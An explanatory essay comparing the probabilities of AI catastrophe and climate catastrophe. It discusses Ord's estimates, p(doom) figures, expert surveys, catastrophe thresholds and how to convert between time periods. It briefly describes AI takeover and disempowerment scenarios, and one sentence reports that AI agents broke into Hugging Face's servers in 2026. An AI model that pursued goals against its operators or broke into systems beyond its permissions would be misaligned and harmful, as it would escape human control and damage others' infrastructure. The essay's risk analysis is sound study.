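# Comparing the probability of AI catastrophe with that of climate catastrophe

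## What is being compared, and the best-known figures

Artificial intelligence and climate change both appear on most lists of things that could wreck human civilisation. Writers usually compare them by the probability that each will cause a catastrophe this century. Philanthropists, governments and people choosing a career use these probabilities to argue about where effort should go. But the figures come from very different fields and often describe different events, so the gap between them means little until one knows what each measures.

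The best-known estimates of the two risks come from Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose aims are not those of humanity) and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Both figures come from a longer table of his personal estimates.

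| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
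| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | about 17% |

### What Ord was estimating

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA's forum commentary on the table, quotes this definition and the forms Ord allows it to take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia it never escapes. People often shorten all this to "extinction". Stern (2023) does so throughout *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, and so did one of Ord's interviewers. But extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, so its probability can be no higher than the figure in the table and might be a good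 deal lower.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies of it, as he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, an episode of the careers podcast *80,000 Hours*. This matters most for climate change, where the effects lag far behind the emissions. If warming passed a point of no return in 2090 and civilisation collapsed in 2200, Ord would count that as a catastrophe of this century.

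Ord guesses that the total risk would be about 1 in 3 if everyone carried on as now. The table's total is half that because he expects people to respond as the dangers become plain, above all in AI and engineered pandemics, where he thinks near misses will alert them. The AI figure of 1 in 10 therefore already includes some future caution, and a reader who expects less caution than Ord does has reason to put the risk higher.

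Ord's figures are not meant to be very precise. He told Wiblin and his colleagues that he had tried to "cordon off" these subjective estimates from the scientific numbers elsewhere in the book, and that his arguments would not force a reader to share them. He gave them anyway because words like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten. In the caption to his table, he asks readers to take only the order of magnitude (the nearest power of ten) from each row, since "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A commenter under MichaelA's post explained where the 3 probably comes from. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between one power of ten and the next is the square root of ten, or about 3.16, so an error much larger than 3 would have rounded to a different power of ten.

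MichaelA found even this surprisingly confident for such a topic, and joked that the true values might be 10 to 50 times higher or lower. If Ord's margin is right, the probability is between about 3% and 30% for AI and between about 0.03% and 0.3% for climate change. Even with the lowest figure for AI and the highest for climate change, an AI catastrophe would be about eleven times as likely. But if the AI estimate were ten times too high and the climate estimate ten times too low, the two would be equally likely.

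There is a further doubt about what the AI row contains. MichaelA lists several quite different disasters that might belong there:

- an AI that pursues goals of its own against the wishes of its operators;
- one that tries to do as they wish and makes a catastrophic mistake;
- one that faithfully serves a malicious operator;
- one that acts on values people think they hold and would reject on reflection;
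- AI that does harm indirectly, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord mainly discusses an AI that seizes control. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines as "other threats", but doesn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. If it doesn't, his estimate of the total risk from AI would have to be higher.

### What Ord changed in 2024

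Ord revisited the table in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new numbers. He explained that his estimates were mostly round powers of ten and that none of the risks had changed enough to shift one. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

Ord had two reasons for lowering his estimate of the risk from climate change. The world's emissions were running well below the worst path that scientists had considered, and researchers had grown more confident that the climate would not respond to carbon in an extreme way. He pointed out that lower emissions mean people reduced the danger, while the better understanding of the climate means the danger had always been smaller than estimated.

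On AI, he thought the new race between the largest technology companies was bad, the surge of interest from governments was good, and the move from game-playing systems to language models was a bit of both. He was partly reassured because language models are not inherently agents (systems that act on their own to pursue goals), so the scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply to them. But he expected people to make agents out of them, and they have since done so. In 2026 a group of such agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so this reason for reassurance is now much weaker.

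### Reading the numbers

In "1 in N" notation, each zero added to N makes the chance ten times smaller. Ord's two figures differ by two zeros, so one chance is 100 times the other.

Stern, a data scientist, sets out the two usual views of what a figure like "1 in 10" means for an event that can happen only once. The frequency view treats a probability as a summary of repeated events. A die shows three on one roll in six, and when a good weather forecaster says "1 in 6", it rains about a sixth of the time. Asteroids nearly fit this view because craters on the moon record past impacts. The Bayesian view, named after the statistician Thomas Bayes, treats a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. New evidence should then change the number. Ord's figures for AI and climate change are degrees of belief, as are nearly all the figures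 offered for either catastrophe.

Stern distinguishes between calibration and discrimination. Probabilities are calibrated if the values themselves are right, so that things given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Discrimination requires only that more likely things get higher numbers. Stern sees no basis for thinking Ord's values are calibrated, and suggests reading them as a ranking. But people use the table for decisions that need more than a ranking. A donor deciding how to split a budget, for example, needs to know not only which danger is more likely but also whether it is twice or a hundred times as likely. People also disagree about the ranking, and Stern himself would put the AI risk much lower than Ord does.

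A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Estimates of catastrophe lean on these heavily, because most catastrophes need several things to go wrong in turn. The multiplication rule joins the steps together:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The last term is the probability of B given A. Ord's AI figure is an example. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. One person could quote the 20% and another the 10% and still agree completely, because only the first is assuming that the machine exists.

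"Given A" means that the second probability must be estimated for a world in which A has happened. Multiplying the chance of extreme warming by the chance that harvests fail across several continents in an ordinary decade would give far too small an answer, because extreme warming would make such failures likely.

The percentages in Ord's table sum to about 19%, but that total counts twice the cases in which two dangers would both have struck. If the dangers are independent, multiplying the chances of escaping each one (90% for AI, 96.7% for engineered pandemics, and so on) gives about an 82% chance of escaping them all. That leaves about an 18% chance that at least one strikes, which is close to Ord's 1 in 6.

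### Chance and severity

The word "risk" tends to blur how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, separates the two by defining risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of them and a 0.5% chance of one that kills everybody both have an expected toll of 40 million deaths. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses similar arithmetic to argue for work on AI safety. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives.

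Two disasters with equal death tolls may not be equally bad. Ord's main concern is the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy, and by that standard no disaster that humanity recovers from compares with extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), he gives the Black Death as an example of a global catastrophe that was nowhere near existential, because civilisation did not collapse. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, which is enough to meet a common definition of a global catastrophe (the death of 10% of humanity).

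Ord's climate figure of 1 in 1,000 is likewise his estimate of the chance that climate change permanently destroys humanity's future. It excludes floods, famines and heat deaths on any lesser scale, however many people they kill. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he began the book expecting to show that climate change posed hardly any existential risk, though he believed it could still be "absolutely terrible" and might bring a global catastrophe. He found it harder than expected to show that the existential risk was so low.

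### How each field talks about risk

Climate scientists seldom estimate the probability that civilisation will collapse. They divide the problem into parts, which Ord phrases as three questions: how much carbon will people emit, how much warming will it cause, and how much damage will the warming do? For the first, researchers have used scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways, each representing a different strength of greenhouse effect in 2100. Scientists work out what would follow from each scenario, but they don't estimate how likely governments are to bring it about.

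The second part does have probabilities, given as a range for climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. This warming would be about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but water vapour and clouds amplify it by an amount that is hard to estimate. For decades the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance that the true value was in the range, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. In its latest assessment, the panel narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and put the chance of a value below 5°C at 95%.

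That procedure doesn't give a probability for the end of civilisation. Anyone who wants to estimate one, as Ord did, has to extend the chain beyond what most of the science covers.

AI researchers, by contrast, often go straight to the worst outcome and give it a single probability, known as p(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Such figures usually come without a range and often without a deadline. Some of the people who give them do not mean them as forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has long spoken of 10% to 20%. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview he gave to the *Guardian*, Hinton said that he was not predicting anything and wanted only to convey that something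 extremely serious might really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

A number chosen to sound serious is sensible as a warning but nearly useless in a comparison, because it can't meaningfully be called twice, or 100 times, a number that someone calculated from emissions and temperatures. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, recommends tying a forecast to something objective and giving it a deadline. Tetlock is now part of an automated project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. This use of graded outcomes and dates is much closer to the way climate scientists work, and people could survive the smaller losses and check the forecasts.

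Comparing a likely range for warming directly with p(doom) is especially misleading, because the range describes the middle of the possible outcomes and p(doom) is the probability of an extreme one. Much of the existential risk that Ord saw in climate change came from the 1 in 6 chance that warming would exceed the likely range, which a summary of the range leaves out.

### What has to match

Before anyone divides one probability by another, the two have to agree in at least these respects.

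- The outcome. Extinction, existential catastrophe and the death of 10% of humanity are different events, and the first can never be more probable than either of the others.
- The horizon, meaning the period in which the event must fall, and also the moment at which it counts as having happened. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reports a *Lancet* commission's view that malicious use of AI could end humanity before 2100 and climate breakdown only in later centuries. A cut-off at 2100 would drop the climate risk from that comparison altogether. Ord's rule about the point of no return could bring it back.
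- The conditions. One number may assume present policies and the other a vigorous response, or one may take for granted that someone has already built a very powerful AI.
- The cause. If drought sets off a war and the war goes nuclear, the deaths could belong to the climate row or the nuclear row. A terrorist who makes a plague with the help of a chatbot raises the same problem for AI.
- The method. Ord's two figures at least share an author, who used his own judgement for both. A p(doom) from an AI researcher beside a figure from a climate model does not have even that in common.

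Matching the estimates does not make them agree, but it shows where people differ. The forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone, in much less time, above 10%. Killing everyone would include killing a billion people, so the two estimates conflict however the terms are defined, and at least one of them is wrong about AI.

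## Which outcomes count as a catastrophe

Anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as one. Researchers use very different thresholds, and their choice can determine whether AI or climate change looks more dangerous before anyone has weighed any evidence.

### The thresholds in use

Extinction is the strictest criterion, because it requires every human to die. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes the permanent collapse of civilization and permanent dystopia. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", where disempowerment means humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

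Other researchers define a catastrophe partly by how many people die. In *Climate Endgame*, a call for more research on worst-case warming, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) set one threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population and another at 25%. Both definitions also require severe disruption of vital systems such as the food supply. They chose 10% because a loss of that size has precedents and 25% because it would be unprecedented, and they admit that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary.

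The Forecasting Research Institute also used a 10% threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts) estimated risks to humanity. But the deaths had to occur within five years, as the institute's research director explained in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, uses a much lower threshold for its top level of harm, which starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

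| Definition | Deaths required | Speed | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Any | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | None | Any | Yes |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment (AI surveys) | None | Any | Yes |
| Global catastrophic risk (Kemp and colleagues) | 25% of humanity | Years or decades | No |
| Global decimation risk (Kemp and colleagues) | 10% of humanity | Years or decades | No |
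| Catastrophe (the tournament) | 10% of humanity | Within five years | No |
| Catastrophic harm (Saeri and colleagues) | 1 million, or none if other damage is great enough | Within the five years of the forecast | No |

With about eight billion people alive, 25% is two billion deaths and 10% is 800 million. A million is one person in 8,000.

Climate change tends to look like the greater risk when the threshold for catastrophe is low, and AI when it is high. Warming could plausibly kill millions of people through heat, hunger and disease, but it is much harder to see how it would kill everybody. *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say* (Borenstein, 2022) reports that Luke Kemp led the call for research on the worst cases but thinks extinction this century is highly unlikely. By contrast, the AI scenario at the centre of Ord's book ends with humanity losing everything at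 once.

But counting only extinction as a catastrophe lowers the AI probability too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in scattered places and very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would probably leave survivors. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail, but most of that explanation is unnecessary for predicting only that humanity will lose control.

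### What a low threshold does to the numbers

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. They recruited experts from 37 countries who each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three rounds.

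The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories. Experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each category. For each category, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Everyone did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as now and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

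Under business as usual, the panel's average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. Some of the highest figures were these:

| Category of AI risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
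| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Precautions lowered the expected severity in every category, but the chance of catastrophe in each remained at least 5%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were among the categories that stayed above 10%.

The panel thought that users of AI and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that most of the responsibility lay with governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Among industries, it judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed. The experts agreed less about which risks were most concerning. Each could pick three from the whole list, and only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

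Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century was for a far worse outcome than the 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe within five years, although the second figure sounds far more alarming. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with the tournament's forecasts for 2030, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for a threshold of 800 million deaths. The panel's 21.5% is about 60 times the highest of those forecasts.

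The threshold can't explain the whole gap, because the respondents also differed. Experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about it. Adding up the 18 probabilities would be a mistake, since one disaster could belong to several categories.

The study's scale covers ten kinds of harm, and its top level, "catastrophic", includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, the global collapse of democracy and a worldwide loss of privacy, so an expert who gave 20% to catastrophe might have had any of these in mind. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because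 some of the harms already cost more than that every year.

The environmental category suggests where climate change might rank on such a scale. It covers the harm from building and running AI systems, including the energy that data centres use and the carbon footprint of their hardware. Only 34 experts felt qualified to rate it, but on average they put the chance of catastrophe at 12% even after precautions. AI accounts for a small part of the world's emissions, so anyone who accepts that 12% would presumably have to give a much higher figure for the emissions of the whole world economy. Climate change would then rank above most of the AI risks in the study.

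### Why the tournament left climate change out

Nobody in the tournament gave a probability that climate change would cause a catastrophe or extinction. The tournament is still the most obvious place to look for a comparison of the two risks, because the same people answered carefully worded questions about several threats. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the report on the tournament by Karger and colleagues, gives two reasons for the gap. On the advice of experts, the team judged that the effects of climate change would be "too slow-moving to meet our 'catastrophic' threshold" of 10% of humanity dead within five years. Climate experts had also said in pilot interviews that they would put an extremely low probability on extinction.

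The organisers left climate change out of the catastrophe question because its harm would come too slowly to count, however many people it might eventually kill. They left it out of the extinction question because of a judgement about how likely it was to cause extinction, which they could have tested by asking every participant for a probability.

The tournament gives a figure for AI but none for climate change, which is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, lists nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI as the global risks that participants judged. Its later review of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, includes climate change among the threats covered, and the tournament did ask short-run questions on renewable energy and carbon capture. Readers might mistake the missing figure for an estimate of zero.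 In principle, the tournament's totals for catastrophe and extinction from any source include climate change, but nobody can extract its share.

A time limit is useful because about 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so 10% of humanity dies roughly every 13 years without any catastrophe. A short window makes it easier to distinguish a disaster from these ordinary deaths.

But a five-year window can miss dangers that kill slowly. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2012. Those deaths came from air pollution rather than warming, but they give an idea of how large a slow toll can be. At 10 million a year, 800 million people would die over 80 years, which would reach the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. Any five-year period would include at most 50 million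 of those deaths, or about 0.6% of humanity, so the tournament's definition would not count them as a catastrophe.

Dropping the speed test lets such deaths count, but researchers must then estimate excess deaths by modeling how many people would have died without warming. Kemp and colleagues allow "years or decades", which would suit climate change much better than five years, but they don't set an upper limit on the number of decades.

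Speed doesn't separate the two risks perfectly. People might hand power to machines over several decades, which, like rising seas, would be too slow to meet a five-year test. Kemp and colleagues describe how slow warming could turn fast. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and then a war or other disaster might stop the spraying. The warming that the particles had held back would arrive within years. If harvests failed as a result, the deaths could well fall inside the tournament's window.

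### Permanence, and disempowerment without deaths

Under a test of permanence, famines that killed a billion people would not count as a catastrophe if civilisation recovered, but a gradual and irreversible handover of every important decision to AI would count even if nobody died. Many people would find this ranking strange. Ord accepts it because he is concerned about the long-term future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, or who doubts that anyone can foresee the far future, has little reason to accept it.

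Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and any realistic means of regaining it. They add that people might remain alive and even prosperous. Delegating decisions to machines doesn't by itself count as a catastrophe, because people could still replace the machines or change the rules. It becomes one when people can no longer do either, perhaps without a single event that marks the date.

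Climate change has no close counterpart to this. In Gizmodo's collection of expert opinions, *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?*, Kennedy Mbeva of Cambridge mentions small island states that may vanish under the sea. Their way of life would be lost even if everyone moved to safety. That would be a permanent loss without deaths, but only for a few countries. John Halstead's report *Climate Change & Longtermism* considers two global outcomes, a lasting change for the worse in human values and a long economic stagnation. Either might count as existential if it never ended, though warming would have to cause it through a long series of political and economic effects.

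The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" widens a question about AI far more than it would widen the same question about climate change. It also makes the answers hard to compare with other estimates. A researcher who answers 5% might mean a 5% chance that everyone dies, or a 5% chance that everyone lives comfortably under AI control.

Climate change could also contribute to a permanent catastrophe, despite its reputation as a recoverable one. Kemp and colleagues worry about what they call latent risk, which does little harm in quiet times but becomes dangerous in a crisis. A society might cope with three degrees of warming in peacetime, but the same warming could prevent it from recovering after a nuclear war. An estimate that counts only deaths caused directly by heat, floods and hunger would leave this risk out.

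Nobody could check most forecasts of permanent loss, because survivors of a collapse would have to wait indefinitely to be sure that no recovery was coming. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead estimated the probability of extinction and mass death, which have observable signs.

### Using a curve instead of a threshold

A single threshold discards most of what a forecaster believes about severity. An exceedance curve keeps it by giving, for every level of harm $x$, the probability that the actual harm $X$ reaches or passes that level:

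$$S(x) = P(X \geq x)$$

The curve cannot rise as $x$ increases, because any disaster that kills a billion people also kills at least a million. Insurers draw such curves for losses from storms and earthquakes.

The example below uses invented figures for two hazards to show why this helps. One often does a lot of damage but hardly ever destroys everything. The other usually does no damage but is ruinous when it does.

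| Number of deaths | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 60% | 15% |
| At least 80 million | 10% | 8% |
| At least 800 million | 1% | 5% |
| Everyone | 0.01% | 3% |

Hazard A is four times as likely as B to kill a million people, and B is 300 times as likely as A to kill everyone. The curves cross somewhere between 80 million and 800 million deaths. Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore publish opposite rankings if they chose different death thresholds for a catastrophe. People who put AI first often seem to think of climate change as hazard A and AI as hazard B. A sceptic about AI would write much smaller numbers throughout B's column, and then the curves might never cross.

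The tournament's totals for all dangers together give two rough points on a real curve. By 2100, superforecasters saw a 9% chance of a catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, while experts saw 20% and 6%. Experts were thus about twice as worried as superforecasters at the lower threshold and six times as worried at the higher one. Dividing each group's second number by its first shows where they part company. If a catastrophe happens, superforecasters expect it to end in extinction about one time in nine, and experts expect this three times in ten. (This is approximate, partly because the five-year limit applied only to the catastrophe question.)

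The area under the curve is the expected harm:

$$E[X] = \int_0^{\infty} S(x)\,dx$$

If $X$ is the share of humanity that dies, the superforecasters' two figures imply that this area is at least 0.1 × 9% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.8% of humanity, which is about 144 million people. Half of that comes from the 1% chance of extinction. Raising the extinction figure by one percentage point would add nine times as much to the total as raising the catastrophe figure by one point, even though there is less evidence about extinction than about any other outcome.

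Exceedance curves still need a single unit of harm. Deaths work for famine, war and plague, but a disempowerment that killed no one would count as zero, the same as a year in which nothing happened. Saeri and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with their five levels, which amount to a crude exceedance curve, but they put privacy and mass death on the same level. It seems better to draw the curve for deaths and state the chance of disempowerment separately. The curve also needs a stated time window, or slow and sudden deaths will get mixed up again.

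### The dispute over "existential"

Many scientists and politicians, including UN secretary-general António Guterres, call climate change an "existential threat", but they don't all mean the same thing. In Gizmodo's collection of expert views, the climatologist Michael Mann uses the phrase to mean a threat to civilisation, and thinks extinction is very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios. The psychologist Renée Lertzman uses it to mean that climate change raises questions about what it is to be human. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, would reserve "existential" for threats to existence. He calls it an "abuse of the phrase" to include survival in a much reduced state, though he thinks that outcome matters a great deal and prefers the term "global catastrophic risk" because it includes such outcomes. By his literal standard, AI that disempowered people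 without killing them wouldn't be an existential catastrophe either.

Cambridge researchers Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, give three reasons why it is misguided to ask whether climate change is an existential risk. First, risk comes in degrees, so a yes or no answer makes little sense. Second, climate change is a collection of effects on people who differ in exposure and vulnerability, and the result depends on what else is going wrong. They argue that a world with good technology, trusted institutions and international cooperation might cope with three degrees of warming, while a divided world full of autonomous weapons might not. Third, the term "existential risk" is too vague for anyone to settle the question.

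Kemp's earlier chapter makes this last point against Ord, who wants humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. Kemp objects that humanity cannot minimise the risk to something it has not yet defined. A defender of Ord could answer that some losses are clear without a full account of the potential, since an extinct species has none. That answer works for extinction but much less well for borderline cases, such as a stable world that never becomes rich or never leaves Earth. Kemp notes that under some older definitions, even a deliberate decision to stop economic growth would count as an existential catastrophe.

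Beard and Kemp prefer to specify what is under threat, whether the human species or global industrial society, and ask how much climate change adds to the danger in a given scenario. They also warn against replacing the question with an easier one. In Kemp's view, Ord mostly showed that warming would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but people could die out even if the planet remained habitable.

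Human extinction, at least, is arguably well defined. One can ask how likely climate change is to cause it by a given date, which specifies the outcome and allows the answer to be a probability. Kemp defines extinction risk as the likelihood that humans die out in a particular period. Forecasters can also work with such questions. In *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change*, an exercise for the Forethought Foundation, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters 22 questions about the long-term risks of climate change, and human extinction was one of the subjects.

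That reply doesn't define "causes", and a scenario from Kemp shows why this is a problem. In it, the world has warmed by 4°C by 2075, partly because machine learning used more energy than expected. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles to cool the planet. This inflames tensions in societies already full of deepfakes, and a nuclear war follows. The war stops the spraying, temperatures soar, and a modified smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory. The last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand, scarred by smallpox and short of food.

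Extinction is a clear outcome, but its cause could be disputed if climate change, war, a virus and AI all contributed. Kemp concludes that no single hazard is an existential risk. If he is right, that includes AI, and a fair comparison would estimate how much AI and climate change each add to the total danger.

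## Time periods and conditions attached to an estimate

A 10% chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years is much more alarming than a 10% chance within a hundred, but in headlines both become "10%". Many estimates also depend on assumptions about what people will do in the meantime, such as that companies will keep building AI as fast as they can.

### Converting between time periods

The simplest conversion assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of the event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet, never changes. If the rate is $h$ per year, the probability that the event happens within $T$ years is

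$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

The term $e^{-hT}$ is the chance of getting through all $T$ years safely. Rearranging the formula gives the rate behind a stated probability:

$$h = -\frac{\ln(1-P)}{T}$$

For a 10% chance of catastrophe in ten years, the annual rate $h$ is 0.105 divided by 10, or about 1.05%. If that rate lasted for a century, the total chance would be about 65%. Multiplying 10% by ten would give 100%, which is wrong because it leaves out the chance of surviving all ten decades, which is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

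| Starting figure | Rate per year | Chance in a decade | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 10% in a century | 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% |
| 0.1% a year (the Stern Review) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

### The Stern Review's extinction rate

The last row comes from the *Stern Review* (2006), a study of the economics of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern (not the data scientist who suggested reading Ord's table as a ranking) led for the British government. Stern needed the 0.1% for a purpose other than forecasting human extinction, although it looks like such a forecast.

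Economists use a discount rate to decide how much to spend now on preventing harm later. The usual formula is

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the growth of consumption, $\eta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and $\delta$ reduces the weight of future people's welfare simply because it comes later. Stern thought that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they are born, so the only good reason to set $\delta$ above zero is that future people might never exist. He therefore set $\delta$ to 0.1%, the yearly chance he assumed that something like a meteorite or a nuclear war would wipe out humanity.

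At that rate, harm to people living a century from now keeps about 90% of its weight. At the economist William Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, it keeps only 22%. This difference is a large part of why Stern favoured much faster cuts in emissions than Nordhaus did. Nordhaus had chosen his rate to fit market returns. If 1.5% were the annual chance of extinction, the chance over a century would be 78%.

The review conceded that even a chance of nearly 1 in 10 per century seemed high, since humanity would have been remarkably lucky to last this long. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and our species is about 300,000 years old. However, nuclear weapons may have made the present more dangerous than the past. The 9.5% is an assumption about extinction from any cause, not an estimate of the danger from climate change. In 2016, *The Atlantic* mistakenly presented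 the rate as a scholarly estimate and had to publish a correction.

### Why a constant rate fits neither risk

If the rate changes over time, the formula needs the sum of the rates in each year:

$$P(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it, while a step risk comes from a single dangerous transition. McAleese treats the creation of the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) as a step risk. The risk would jump when the superintelligence appeared and then stop growing, because either the catastrophe would have happened or a well-behaved superintelligence would be protecting humanity from other threats.

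On this view, a 10% chance in the next ten years need not imply 65% over the century, which is the figure a constant rate would give. If all the danger falls in those ten years, the figure for the century is also 10%. If the rate halves every decade, it is about 19%. Someone who says "10% in a decade" and someone who says "10% in a century" may therefore hold the same belief, though under a constant rate their estimates of the risk per decade would differ about tenfold.

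But treating AI risk as a single step is probably too simple. Several companies and countries are building these systems, and one company's safe AI might not stop another's dangerous one. The risk that someone uses AI to make a weapon is also a state risk, because it lasts as long as people who would do so have access to AI. Nobody knows when the step will come, so a forecaster has to spread its risk over all the years in which it might.

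The risk from AI also depends on when superintelligence is built. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Each year of delay would add only 0.0001 points of risk from natural disasters and, if Ord's climate estimate of 1 in 1,000 is spread evenly over the century, about 0.001 points from climate change. If McAleese's guess is even roughly right, delaying AI would therefore reduce the total risk considerably, but very little evidence supports the rate of one point a year.

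Climate risk, by contrast, grows as long as emissions continue and remains after they stop, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and much of it stays there for centuries. Suppose Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century is right and the yearly rate climbs steadily from zero. The chance of a catastrophe in the first decade would then be 1 in 100,000, ten times lower than a constant rate would give. If the rate kept climbing, the chance in the following century would be about 3 in 1,000, three times as high as in this one. The steady climb is only an illustration, but any rising rate makes climate change look safer over a short period.

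Ice sheets respond so slowly to warming that the seas will go on rising for centuries after temperatures level off. A catastrophe can therefore have two dates, one when it becomes unavoidable and one when it happens. Ord uses the first, but most forecasting questions are about the second. The two dates might be weeks apart for a sudden AI takeover, but could be more than a century apart for climate change.

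### The public estimates of autumn 2026

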